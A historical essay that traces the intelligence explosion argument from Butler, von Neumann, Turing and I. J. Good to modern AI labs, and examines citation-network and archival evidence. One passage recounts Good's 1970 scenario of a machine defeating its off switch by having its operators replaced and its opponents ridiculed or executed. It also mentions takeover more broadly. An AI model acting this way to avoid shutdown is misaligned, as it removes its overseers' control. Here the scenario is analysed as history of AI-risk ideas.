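# How the idea of an intelligence explosion spread from essays and fiction into AI laboratories

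## What the argument says and how its spread can be traced

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical runaway rise in machine intelligence that would start once machines could design better machines. The British statistician I. J. Good used the phrase in a 1965 essay, and for decades the idea lived mainly in essays, science fiction and internet discussion. AI companies now write about it in their safety policies. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) describes self-improving AI as something that was once philosophical speculation but that AI researchers now actively pursue.

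The AI theorist Marcus Hutter (2012) wrote in *Can Intelligence Explode?* that the ideas took many decades to get from science fiction to popular science magazines and then to serious philosophers. That sounds right, but it is hard to check because it is a claim about who learned what from whom. Checking such a claim takes an exact statement of the argument, so that a reader can tell whether two authors hold the same one, and some way of telling whether an author learned it from others or reached it independently.

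### The argument in five steps

Good imagined a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual activity. The argument needs less than that, since only skill at designing machines does any work in it:

1. A machine comes to surpass human designers at intellectual work.
2. Designing machines is intellectual work.
3. So the machine can design a machine better than itself.
4. The new machine is a better designer too, so the step repeats.
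5. The gains do not run out too soon.

Hardly anyone disputes that design is intellectual work. But turning a design into a machine also requires running experiments and building a chip factory, and a cleverer designer may not make those go much faster.

The inference that the machine can improve on itself is weaker than it seems. It assumes that because people built the first machine, a better designer should be able to build a better one. But thousands of people built the first machine over many years, using one another's tools, and a machine that is a better designer than each of them individually might still be worse than all of them together. The usual reply is that software is easy to copy, so the machine's owners can run thousands of copies too.

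For the step to repeat, each new machine has to be better at designing machines. One that is better only at chess would be no better at designing its successor. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) make this precise with a three-level scale borrowed from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Programs on the bottom level alter their own code without getting better at anything, like computer viruses that change shape to avoid detection. Programs on the middle level improve at a task, with diminishing returns, but their method of improving stays fixed. Programs on the top level improve their own capacity to improve, and this is the level required for the argument.

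Most of the dispute is about whether the gains run out. A toy calculation shows what is at stake. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of ability, and every later redesign adds *r* times as much as the one before it. The total gain is then

10 × (1 + *r* + *r*² + *r*³ + …).

If *r* is one half, the total never passes 20, however many redesigns follow. If *r* is exactly 1, ability climbs by 10 each time, which is steady progress, not an explosion. If *r* is 1.5, the tenth redesign alone adds about 384. The outcome therefore depends on *r*, which nobody knows and which need not stay constant. The words "too soon" matter as well, because the gains could fizzle out near 20 units and still leave the machine far above any person.

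How quickly a machine is redesigned is a separate question from how capable it becomes. If the first redesign takes one year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many would fit within two years. Hutter therefore distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. A machine that thinks ordinary thoughts a million times faster has undergone a speed explosion, but not necessarily an intelligence explosion.

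Sceptics have given several reasons to expect a low *r*. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) collects those of the computer scientist Toby Walsh: physics may set an upper bound on intelligence, better learning algorithms may be hard to find, and there is no particular reason for improvement to take off at the human level. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) models the machine as an ideal statistical reasoner performing a single task, prediction, and finds that rewriting the algorithm alone gains far too little for an explosion. More hardware and data would help, but according to the paper they would probably get harder to acquire as the machine grows. The result covers only one task and one idealised predictor, and the paper does not call it decisive.

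Some evidence also comes from experiments. Zhang and colleagues report that most loops in which an AI system improves itself unaided level off quickly. In Self-Refine, a method from 2023, a language model criticises and rewrites its own answers, which stop improving after a few rounds. This is evidence against the idea that a model can keep improving by rereading its own work. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that AI systems can drive progress by helping to train their successors, because Self-Refine never changes the underlying model.

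### Five terms that authors mix up

The mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system improves itself or builds its successor, and each gain helps produce the next. A program does this on a small scale when it rewrites its own bug-finding routine and then uses the better routine to find bugs in that same routine.

An intelligence explosion happens if recursive self-improvement keeps accelerating. For example, a system might take a year to design its successor, the successor might take six months to design the next one, and within a few rounds no human researcher could follow the work. Recursive self-improvement can also taper off, as it does when *r* is one half, and then there is no explosion.

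Superintelligence is a level of ability, however it is reached. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden, 2023) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". A chess program that beats every grandmaster does not qualify, because it excels in only one field. A machine that outdid the best chemists, generals and novelists would qualify, even if engineers had spent two hundred years building it by hand. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) notes that Bostrom also allows for routes without self-improving software, such as brain emulation and biological enhancement.

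Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI, and it is usually described as fast or slow. A fast, or "hard", takeoff might last a month, while a slow, or "soft", one might last forty years, which would give parliaments time to pass laws about it.

Of the five terms, "singularity" varies most in meaning. According to Burden, the mathematician John von Neumann used it in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes incomprehensibly rapid, and it caught on only after a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist. For Vinge, it is the point beyond which superhuman intelligence makes the future unpredictable. We could not predict, for example, what cities would look like twenty years after the first superhuman machine. The futurist Ray Kurzweil set the date of his version at 2045.

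Zhang and colleagues distinguish three of these terms, with the singularity as the end state, the explosion as the process that leads there and recursive self-improvement as what drives it. Ordinary usage is less consistent, and *Intelligence explosion*, a reference entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives "singularity" as another name for the same event. This can mislead historians, because authors who use the same word may hold different views, and others may accept the whole argument without ever using it.

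### Citation networks

The most systematic way to trace an idea is to map which texts cite which. In a citation network, each text is a point, called a node, and a link joins it to each earlier text it cites. Because texts nearly always cite older ones, following the links from old to new almost never leads back to the same text.

In 1964 Eugene Garfield and colleagues compared a citation network with Isaac Asimov's history of DNA research and found that the two largely agreed, as Batagelj recounts in *Efficient Algorithms for Citation Network Analysis* (2003). In 1989 Norman Hummon and Patrick Doreian added main-path analysis, which weights each citation link by the number of different paths from the oldest text to the newest that run through it, then looks for the chain of links with the greatest weight. Batagelj calculates a link's weight quickly by multiplying the number of paths that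 lead into its start by the number that lead on from its end.

For example, in an invented network of five texts, A is an old essay, B a conference paper, C a magazine article, D a book and E a company's safety policy. B and C cite A, D cites B and C, and E cites both D and A. Three paths then run from A to E: A–B–D–E, A–C–D–E and A–E.

| Link | Paths from A to the link's start | Paths from the link's end to E | Weight |
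|---|---|---|---|
| A–B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A–C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A–E | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B–D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C–D | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D–E | 2 | 1 | 2 |

Two of the three paths use D–E, so it is the main link, and the idea seems to have reached the company mainly through the book. The main path is the one whose links have the largest total weight. Both paths through the book score 1 + 1 + 2 = 4, and the direct path scores 1. Because of the tie, the method doesn't determine whether the main path runs through the conference paper or the magazine article.

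Suppose the policy's writers got the idea directly from the old essay and added the book later because a reviewer expected to see it. The network would be the same, with a weight of 2 on the link to the book and 1 on the link to the essay, even though the idea came from the essay.

Price and Evans (2025), in *Understanding Main Path Analysis*, tested the method on artificial networks and on more than twenty real ones. They found that choosing the path with the most links works about as well as using the traditional weights. Because any single path leaves out many texts of similar importance, they recommend keeping every text that lies on some longest path, which in the invented network means all five. They acknowledge that nobody can prove the method captures how innovations spread, since bibliographies don't record social and institutional influences.

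That last point matters a great deal for the intelligence explosion. *Referenced Publication Year Spectroscopy (RPYS) and Algorithmic Historiography* (2016), a study of one researcher's collected papers, explains that a main path should exist only when the literature forms a self-contained field that builds little on outside knowledge. The literature on the intelligence explosion is very far from that. Novels have no reference lists, members of mailing lists answer one another without footnotes, and dinner conversations leave no citations to count.

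Citation networks also contain links that shouldn't be there, because people cite works they have not read. Simkin and Roychowdhury's *Read before you cite!* (2002) used misprints to estimate how common this is. Of the 4,300 citations to a famous physics paper, 196 had a misprint in the reference. Only 45 of the misprints were distinct, and one appeared 78 times. Two people are very unlikely to make the same mistake in a page number by chance, so at least 151 of the 196 citers must have copied the reference from somebody else's list. If the other 45 all looked at the original, then 23% of the 196 had read it. A fuller model, in which people who copy references also make new mistakes, gives 22%, and the study's main estimate is that about a fifth of citers had read the paper.

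The number is less certain than it looks. Someone can copy a reference out of laziness and still have read the paper, and *An introduction to the theory of citing* notes that this point is much debated. The main estimate also rests on one physics paper, although *Theory of citing* (2011) found the same pattern of repeated misprints for twelve papers. It would be rash to conclude that four in five of the people who cite Good have never opened his essay, though even less justified to assume that they all have.

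As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a citation-network study of the intelligence explosion argument. The closest work is a survey, *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025), which collected 3,437 documents that mention global catastrophic or existential risk. It grouped them by how many references they share and found ten clusters, including one on AI and one on transhumanism, the movement to enhance human beings through technology. Shared references show which texts belong together today, but they give little evidence of which texts influenced which. The search terms also exclude the early history, because Bostrom introduced "existential risk" in the relevant sense only in 2002.

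*Mapping the (R-)Evolution of Technological Fields* (Jurowetzki and Hain, 2014) analysed 1,398 documents on the "technological singularity" from 2011 to 2013, but it linked technologies that writers mention together and ignored citations. *What holds AI safety together*, by two doctoral students, maps co-authors instead of citations, partly because a citation can mean praise, attack or mere politeness. *pyBiblioNet* (Lai, Vilella and colleagues, 2026) presents a free tool that downloads records from a catalogue of some 243 million works and builds a citation network from them, but much of what mattered to the idea's spread was never in a catalogue.

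So far, people have traced the idea by hand. The best example is a timeline of early ideas about AI risk in *AI Risk & Opportunity* by lukeprog (2012). Lukeprog is the screen name of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran a small AI research institute in California. The timeline runs from Samuel Butler in 1863 to Vinge in 1993, with quotations, and Muehlhauser concludes that the ideas "grew and mutated" as they passed from mind to mind. "Mutation" is a useful word for a change in what an argument claims when one author takes it over from another. Counting citations can't detect such a change, so someone has to read both texts.

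### Archives and interviews

Archives fill some of the gaps, because a dated email or mailing-list post can show that a person knew of an idea by a certain day, long before they published anything about it. It can also rule out a supposed influence, since a book published in 2014 cannot have converted someone who was already arguing for the idea in 1996.

However, which messages survive depends on luck and permission. People lose old messages, agree to keep them private, or release only the ones that suit them. Even basic facts about an archive can be uncertain. Muehlhauser wrote that posts to the Extropians, a mailing list of the 1990s, were private before 1998. When a reader pointed out that the public archive held posts from 1996 and 1997, he replied that he had probably got the year wrong. If an idea doesn't appear in such an archive, that is only weak evidence that nobody on the list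 discussed it. A message that does appear shows that somebody sent it, but not that a given subscriber read it.

Interviews and memoirs can record things that no archive holds, such as a dinner, a book lent by a friend, or someone's reason for changing jobs. They are also the easiest evidence to get wrong. People remember the past as neater than it was, so a founder who now runs a large AI company may recall a book as a turning point when it was one of thirty they read that year. People also like to think they influenced others, and many like to think they came up with their ideas themselves.

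A dispute among socialists shows how hard it can be to establish influence. Hyrkkänen (1983) describes it in *Vaikuteanalyysi ja sen vaihtoehdot aatehistoriallisessa tutkimuksessa*, a Finnish article on tracing influences. Eduard Bernstein, a German Marxist, moved to London in 1888 and began going to lectures of the Fabians, English socialists who wanted reform without revolution. By the late 1890s Bernstein wanted much the same thing. The Fabians claimed the credit, and Bernstein denied their influence. One later scholar found his denials too eager and too frequent to be convincing, though it is unclear what Bernstein could have said instead. Hyrkkänen quotes the historian Quentin Skinner, who saw no procedure for "converting testimony about intellectual relationships into evidence about the relationships themselves".

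Skinner also argued that to show one writer influenced another, a historian must show that their doctrines are alike, that the later writer could not have got the doctrine from anyone else, and that the later writer could not have arrived at it alone. Hyrkkänen concludes that in practice nobody can prove influence, and that historians would do better to ask what problem an idea was meant to solve.

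That seems too strong as a general rule. A dated letter that recommends a book, followed by a reply that discusses it, is useful evidence of influence, even if it may not be proof. But Skinner's last condition is unusually hard to meet here. The intelligence explosion argument is five lines long, and a bright teenager could come up with it after thinking about computers for an afternoon, so anyone who states it may have arrived at it independently.

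### Four grades of evidence

Since proof is out of reach, claims of influence have to be sorted by the support they have. Four grades are enough.

The strongest evidence is a dated record of contact, written at the time, such as a letter, an email, a mailing-list exchange or the minutes of a meeting. It shows that the idea had reached a person by a certain date, but whether that person would have acted differently without it is a separate question that often can't be answered.

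The next kind of evidence is a citation. Its value depends on what the citing author does with the source, and the misprint studies are a reason not to take a bare reference at face value. *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, from 1993, quotes Good's passage on the ultraintelligent machine and comments on it, so Vinge had clearly read the passage. The quotation doesn't show when he first met the idea.

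The Bernstein affair shows why a later recollection is weaker evidence. It is more credible when the person had nothing to gain from the story, or when two people who do not get along give the same account. If an old email confirms it, the claim gets the top grade.

Mere resemblance is the weakest evidence that one text influenced another. Skinner (1969), in *Meaning and Understanding in the History of Ideas*, warned against crediting a writer with a view because of "some chance similarity of terminology". Resemblance is stronger evidence when the two texts share something odd. Simkin and Roychowdhury could spot copying because the copied page numbers were wrong, and a shared misquotation is likewise better evidence of influence than a shared good idea.

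In 1949 lectures quoted in Muehlhauser's timeline, von Neumann said that machines above a certain critical size could build machines more complex than themselves, and that the process could "become explosive". Ten years later, Good wrote that a machine able to design a better machine would set off an "explosion". The two passages are strikingly similar, but they don't by themselves show that von Neumann influenced Good. Both men could have taken the word from nuclear chain reactions, which were familiar to scientists at the time.

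## I. J. Good's essays, 1959 to 1982

Irving John Good (1916–2009) was a British statistician who spent much of the Second World War breaking German codes at Bletchley Park. He was the main statistician in a team under the mathematician Alan Turing (Banks, 1996, *A Conversation with I. J. Good*). He was also the Cambridgeshire chess champion in 1939. The film-maker James Barrat writes in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an extract from his 2013 book on AI, that Good and Turing played chess together and talked about machines that might think.

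Good wrote about thinking machines in at least five texts between 1959 and 1982. Most people who quote him quote one paragraph from one of them. The others are also worth reading, because Good kept changing his mind about what would explode and what people should do about it.

### A lecture on artificial neurons

The earliest of the five, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (1959), is mostly about the perceptron, the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt's network of artificial neurons. The perceptron was supposed to learn to recognise shapes without a programmer telling it what a square is. Good, who then worked for the Royal Naval Scientific Service, gave the paper as a talk at an IBM laboratory in New York State on 17 December 1958, and IBM issued it the following June. He was lukewarm about the perceptron, and his list of Rosenblatt's contributions began with picking a good name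 and getting a lot of publicity.

Good discusses what a successful artificial brain would do only on the last page of text. He writes that once somebody has a good enough machine, at a cost of perhaps $100 million, they can use it to design a better one, and then "an 'explosion' will clearly occur". People would hand over all the problems of science and technology to the machines and no longer need to work. Good thinks the result might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, depending on how the machines handle the problem, so it is important to give them the aim of serving human beings.

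In his next, less famous paragraph, Good guessed that no mechanical brain would be really useful until it was near a critical size. If so, the world would pass very quickly from having no very good machine to having a great many excellent ones, which later writers call a hard takeoff. Good already thought research could influence the speed of this transition. He concluded that researchers should work on simulating intelligence on ordinary computers, because that would lengthen the transition and give people a chance to adapt. His guess about critical size has held up poorly, since quite limited machines turned out to be useful for decades.

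He also estimated that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which means between 1972 and 1988 counting from the date of the lecture.

### Lizards, babies and the United Nations

By 1962 Good thought the hard part would be building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), a chapter in a book of speculations that he co-edited, he reasoned that if engineers could do this, they could probably build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby at many times the expense. One with that of a baby Newton would cost only a little more. They could then educate the machine, teach it its own construction and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one.

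At that stage, Good wrote in 1962, there would be an "explosive development in science". According to a note, he meant development far faster than in any science before. This is a weaker claim than the one he is famous for, an explosion in intelligence, which needs one improvement to lead to the next. A single jump in machine ability, with no further improvement, could still produce an explosion in science if the new machine worked through a backlog of unsolved problems.

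Good also gave more thought here than in his famous paragraph to whether the gains would run out. He admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case the main hope of explosive progress would lie in specially bred men and women, but he thought it "odds on" that there was none. In another note he wondered whether a brain with too many neurons would become unmanageable, as a business or a country can. One of the book's editors objected in square brackets that some problems might be so intractable that even a very good artificial intelligence would make slow progress on them. The objection is reasonable, although the editor's example was psychical research.

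The chapter is optimistic about politics. Good wanted there eventually to be only one such machine, an oracle controlled by the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. If America and Russia built the first two, he expected the machines to hold a summit conference, perhaps by satellite, and decide to join together. He guessed all this would happen in 1978.

### The 1965 essay

Good's famous essay, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), began as talks in October 1962 and January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and made slight changes in May 1964. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far outdoes even the cleverest person at every kind of intellectual work. That work includes designing machines, so Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. He therefore called the first such machine "the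 last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

That is nearly all there is about the explosion. Good answers two objections and repeats the claim in his conclusions, and the whole discussion would fit on about a page. The contents list shows where the other pages went:

| Pages | Subject |
|---|---|
| 31–33 | Introduction |
| 33–37 | Ultraintelligent machines and their value |
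| 37–43 | Communication and the representation of meaning |
| 43–54 | Recall and information retrieval |
| 54–74 | Groups of brain cells |
| 74–78 | Meaning explained by groups of brain cells |
| 78–80 | Conclusions |
| 80–88 | Mathematical appendix and references |

Virginia Tech, Good's last university, reissued *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* in 2005 and used the essay's opening as the abstract. That opening is about neural circuitry and does not mention an intelligence explosion.

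The long middle part is a theory of how brains store ideas. The psychologist Donald Hebb had proposed that a concept corresponds to an assembly, a large group of neurons that are active together. Good added subassemblies, smaller groups that several assemblies share. When a person unconsciously registers a few properties of a cow, only subassemblies become active, but these can together help activate the assembly for "cow". When an assembly falls silent, some of its subassemblies stay active for a while and make related thoughts more likely.

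Good used this to put a number on meaning. Take a statement *S* and some assembly *A* that might become active next in the listener's brain. As a first approximation, the meaning of *S* is the set of values, over every possible *A*, of

log [ P(*A*, if the listener hears that *S* is true) / P(*A*, if the listener hears that *S* is false) ].

Suppose a listener has a 40% chance of thinking next of an umbrella after hearing that it is raining, and a 10% chance after hearing that it is not. The ratio is 4, so "umbrella" is part of what "it is raining" means to that listener. If the two chances were equal, the logarithm of the ratio would be zero and "umbrella" would not be part of the meaning.

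All this was meant to make the machine economical. Good reasoned that if each proposition could be worded in 100 ways, a brain that stored wordings would need 10,000 links (100 × 100) to connect two propositions, while a brain that stored meanings would need only one. An affordable machine would therefore have to store meanings too, and Good expected a very large artificial neural network to learn them through positive and negative reinforcement, much as a child does. That forecast has held up better than his suggestion that the artificial neurons communicate by radio, or his view that the machine would more likely than not arrive within the twentieth century.

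An economist had estimated that John Maynard Keynes was worth at least £100 billion to the world. Good half-jokingly valued an ultraintelligent machine at a million times that, a "megakeynes", and doubted that anyone would spend more than a thousandth of a Keynes, or £100 million, to build it. On those figures, the gamble breaks even at a one-in-a-billion chance of success. But Good also remarked that it was uncertain whether the machine's value was positive or negative, and if it is negative, the same arithmetic is an argument against building the machine at any price.

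Good answered two objections. One came from a science fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its job. Good thought that such a machine could still improve itself bit by bit, by adding new equipment. The other came from B. V. Bowden, a computer pioneer, who had argued on television that nobody needs a machine as intelligent as a person, since there is an easier way of making people. Good replied that at double the cost the machine could probably be ultraintelligent. He didn't explain the factor of two, and he gave no reason in this essay for thinking that each improvement would be big enough to keep the process going. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to supply one decades later with a formal treatment. Good's paragraph covers the first four of the argument's five steps, but its only support for the fifth is the word "unquestionably".

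### The off switch and the ethical machine

*Some future social repercussions of computers* (Good, 1970) appeared in the first volume of the *International Journal of Environmental Studies*, where few computer scientists would have looked for it. Much of the paper divides the history and future of computing into thirteen generations, five of them still to come. Good also proposed an association to deal with the dangers of the ultraintelligent machine. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, he hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980, and argued that even a small chance of the machine arriving soon was enough reason to start.

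He also explained why an off switch might not be enough. The machine could recommend that its operators be well-paid older men who would not worry about losing their jobs, and then replace them with robots. It could have its opponents ridiculed as "Ludditeniks" and, if necessary, later imprisoned or executed. Good concluded that people must monitor the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

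The first few steps are the most persuasive because a sensible manager might approve each of them for ordinary reasons. The switch could stop working without any fight between people and machines. The weak point is that Good assumes in this passage, without argument, that the machine would want to stay on.

In the same paper, Good wrote that if the machines took over and people died out, the machines might carry on a complex society with nobody conscious in it. He gave this "zombie" society a utility of zero. He thought that many human societies, in which most people lived in misery and a few in luxury, had a utility below zero, which would make the zombie society preferable to them. So Good could take the possibility of human extinction seriously without being certain that it would be the worst outcome.

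By 1982 Good was wondering how anyone could design an ethical machine when philosophers had failed to settle ethics in 2,500 years. One approach he thought "cannot be ruled out" was to build the ultraintelligent machine first and then ask it to solve the philosophical problems. But people would then have to trust the answers of a machine whose own ethics were still unsettled. The proviso in the 1965 essay is circular in the same way, since a machine must already be fairly docile before anyone can rely on its advice about keeping it under control.

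### Von Neumann and Turing

The idea of machines producing better machines predates Good. Von Neumann came close to it in 1948 and 1949, and his December 1949 lectures are in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (von Neumann, 1966), which Arthur Burks edited after von Neumann's death. Von Neumann began with an apparent contradiction. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, and in general a machine that builds another must contain a full description of the other machine and instructions for building it. Each generation should therefore be simpler than the last, yet living things have descended from far simpler ancestors.

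Von Neumann's solution was to propose a threshold, probably in the millions of parts, below which a machine can make only machines simpler than itself. Larger machines can make others as complicated as themselves or more so, a process he called explosive. By "complication" he meant roughly the difficulty of what an object can do, which is close to ability.

Von Neumann's self-reproducing machines would improve through selection among variants, without a designer. According to *Von Neumann and Natural Selection*, he was looking for the minimum complexity at which evolution by natural selection could begin. *From Idea to Reality*, a chapter on the history of self-reproducing machines, adds that he wanted machines whose offspring could inherit mutations, as a way to produce complex automata that solve real problems. Good's machine deliberately improves its successor, which is then better at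 improving the next one. In his 1959 lecture, Good called natural evolution "extremely wasteful and blind" and pointed out that artificial selection can be intelligent. Von Neumann's threshold is also unrelated to human ability, so it gives no reason to expect trouble when machines reach the human level.

Besides the word "explosion", von Neumann and Good both used the term "critical size", von Neumann for the point where automata can build more complex ones and Good for the point where a mechanical brain becomes useful. But Burks's edition appeared only in 1966, after Good had published his version three times. Good cited another piece by von Neumann in 1959, on a different subject, so he knew some of the work. Turing's 1950 article on whether machines can think, which Good cited in 1962, also compares a mind to an atomic pile of critical size. Because Good could have come to this wording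 in several ways, the case for von Neumann's influence still depends on the similarity between their texts.

In 1951 Turing gave *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951) as a talk for a BBC radio discussion programme made in Manchester. He argued that once machine thinking had started, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers", and that people should expect the machines to take control at some stage. His reasons were that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by conversing with one another. These are reasons to expect machines to keep learning, but in Turing's account no machine designs a better one. Good added that step, which gave a reason for the pace to keep increasing.

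Turing also supposed in 1951 that people might keep machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*). He thought the species should feel greatly humbled even then. Good's passage on the off switch reads like a reply, though he attributes the suggestion only to "some people".

Turing and Good certainly had the opportunity to exchange ideas, but it is unclear who had this one first. When Good mentions the explosion in 1965, he cites three of his own works and traces the idea back to a book review he published in 1951, the year of Turing's broadcast. His 1962 chapter cites the same review. Either man could have influenced the other, or neither. The 1965 essay has more than a hundred references, none of them to Turing or von Neumann.

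### The missing proviso

Barrat complains that people who quote Good's sentence about the last invention almost always leave out its ending, which adds the condition that the machine be docile enough to help people control it. The shortened sentence sounds wholly optimistic. But if the machine doesn't help, people have at least one more thing to invent, and perhaps little time to do it.

"Almost always" is too strong, though. Bostrom quotes the whole sentence in *Superintelligence* (2014), as an extract on Bookmate shows. So does *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*, an article by Connolly, Althaus and Skipper for a university ethics centre. But organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* prints the sentence with a full stop after "make" and no sign that anything is missing. A course page at Roanoke College also stops at "make" and gives Barrat's book as its source. Barrat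 first prints a shortened version, with an ellipsis, then restores the ending and complains about its omission. Whoever compiled the course page seems to have copied the shortened version.

Some accounts trace the short version of the sentence to Ray Kurzweil, whose 2005 book brought the singularity to a wide public. Donoho (2023), in *Data Science at the Singularity*, credits Kurzweil's audacity with having "firmly planted" the idea of the singularity among intellectuals. His large readership put him in a good position to spread the short version, but it is no evidence that he was the first to cut the sentence, since anyone else could have cut it at the same comma.

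Good himself gave the optimistic version, without the proviso, in the conclusions of the 1965 essay, where he predicts the ultraintelligent machine again and writes that "it will be the last invention that man need make". But the quotations above have "need *ever* make", which comes from the earlier passage, so somebody shortened that sentence. It had been easy to check since 1999, when Robert Bradbury put the essay on the web, including the proviso.

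Good's proviso makes the machine's help with control a condition for people needing no more inventions, and leaves open whether they could find a method of control on their own. Barrat reads too much into this when he takes it to mean that Good thought people would not know how to control the machine and would have to learn how from the machine itself. In 1959 Good had simply told people to give the machines the right aim.

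Later readers have also described Good's idea in a word he didn't use. History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity* credits the 1965 essay with the concept, although Good, as Barrat points out, never used the word "singularity". The credit has some basis, because Good wrote in his conclusions that the explosion would transform society "in an unimaginable way", which is close to what Vinge meant by the term. But Good made that remark in passing, and for Vinge the limit on prediction was the main point.

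### Who read the 1970 paper?

In 2012 some people interested in the history of AI risk believed that nobody had yet cited Good's 1970 paper for its treatment of superintelligence, and that *Intelligence Explosion: Evidence and Import* would be the first to do so that year. If they were right, researchers went four decades without the best argument about off switches from their field's founder, and had to work it out again.

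The claim is plausible. The paper did attract some attention when it appeared, but because it let slip details of the secret wartime work with Turing. Other works could cite it for reasons unrelated to ultraintelligent machines, so a citation count can't test the claim. Testing it would require reading every work that cites the paper to see why it does.

One possible exception appears in the same timeline that helped to revive the paper. In *The Ignorance Explosion* (1974), Julius Lukasiewicz wrote that human survival may depend on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, or that the machine "may take over and render the human race redundant". The first half plainly comes from the opening sentence of Good's 1965 essay. The second half is closer to the 1970 paper. Good had mentioned in 1965 that the human race might become redundant, but in 1970 he put takeover and redundancy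 together, imagining that "the machines took over and men became redundant". Lukasiewicz may have combined the two ideas himself, but the shared wording makes it risky to assume that the paper had no readers on this subject before 2012.

Even if Lukasiewicz had read it, the 1970 paper had far less influence than the 1965 essay, which Vinge was quoting by 1993. The association that Good wanted by 1980 did not exist by then. People founded an institute for the purpose twenty years after his deadline. They had the 1965 paragraph to draw on, but there is no sign that they had read the 1970 proposal.

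### Good's change of mind

Barrat went to Virginia after Good's death to talk to his friends. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant and companion for about thirty years, told him that Good had changed his mind about the intelligence explosion. She later found the document she had in mind, a short biography that Good wrote of himself in the third person. The IEEE Computer Society, a professional body for computer engineers, had asked for it when it gave him an award in 1998, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. In it, Good recalled the opening sentence of his 1965 essay, that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He called humans lemmings and thought that international competition would stop them from preventing a takeover by the machines.

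This is strong evidence of what Good thought in 1998. Pendleton's memory alone would count as a later recollection, but Good's own words from the time confirm it. That puts the claim in the top grade, though the note became public only through Barrat, who is not always careful with dates. Barrat says Good was born in 1915, while Banks gives December 1916. He also says that IBM asked Good about the perceptron in 1960 and that the intelligence explosion was "born" two years later, although Good had lectured IBM on both in 1958. These errors don't cast doubt on the passage, because Barrat copied it from a document he had in his hands.

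His description of it as a U-turn is more doubtful. Good had named extermination as a possible outcome in 1959, had said in 1965 that it was uncertain whether the machine's value would be positive or negative, and had described in 1970 how the machine might execute its opponents. In 1998 he wrote only that he "suspects" the worse outcome. His views changed most clearly on politics. In 1962 he expected the American and Russian machines to settle their differences at a summit and merge, but by 1998 he thought rivalry between countries prevented anyone from stopping.

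The note cannot have influenced the people who took up Good's argument in the 1990s and 2000s, since Pendleton was probably the only other person who knew it existed. They knew Good's 1965 view that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine soon.

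## Fiction from Samuel Butler to Vernor Vinge

People were imagining machines that take over from humanity almost a century before Good wrote about the possibility. Most of their stories contain no intelligence explosion, because the machines in them never get better at designing machines. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), for example, artificial workers wipe out everyone except one man. *Encounters with Emergent Deities* (Hipple, 2020), an article on AI in science fiction, notes that the governments and shareholders in the play want more and more of these robots, which then revolt. Human conscripts could have done the same, since revolting does not require any skill at designing machines.

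One way to distinguish a story about an intelligence explosion from one about a machine revolt is to check whether the machines improve themselves. By that test, at least one author wrote about an intelligence explosion before Good did.

### Butler on machines as successors

Samuel Butler, a young Cambridge graduate, went to New Zealand to farm sheep and read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* soon after he arrived. On 13 June 1863 a Christchurch newspaper printed a letter from him under the name Cellarius. *Darwin among the Machines* argued that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants, and that people were creating their own successors. Butler predicted that people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people. He expected the machines to treat people kindly, since they would depend on them for food, repairs and the building of new machines. He then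 called for the immediate destruction of every machine.

Those two positions don't fit together well, and Butler may not have meant either of them seriously. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a book chapter on nineteenth-century ideas about evolving machines, scholars still disagree about whether he was supporting or criticising Darwin's theory.

The letter contains the first step of the argument, that machines come to surpass people, but people make all the improvements. Butler wrote that usefulness to people does for machines what natural selection does for animals. He gave the example of the watch, which descended from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century because watchmakers kept making smaller ones. He knew that machines already helped to make other machines, but a lathe that cuts the parts for a better lathe contributes nothing to the design. He also thought the takeover would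 take "ages".

Butler returned to the subject in his novel *Erewhon* (1872), where he added an economic motive. People put enormous effort into making machines that "breed" better because they believe it is in their interest. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes his view that there seem to be "no limits to the results of accumulated improvements". This is close to the fifth step of the argument, that the gains do not run out too soon. But the breeders are still human, so nothing makes the process speed up as the machines improve.

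In 1865 Butler had tried out the opposite view, that machines are extra limbs of the human body and that progress in machines is therefore human progress. Vinge defended a version of this view in 1993.

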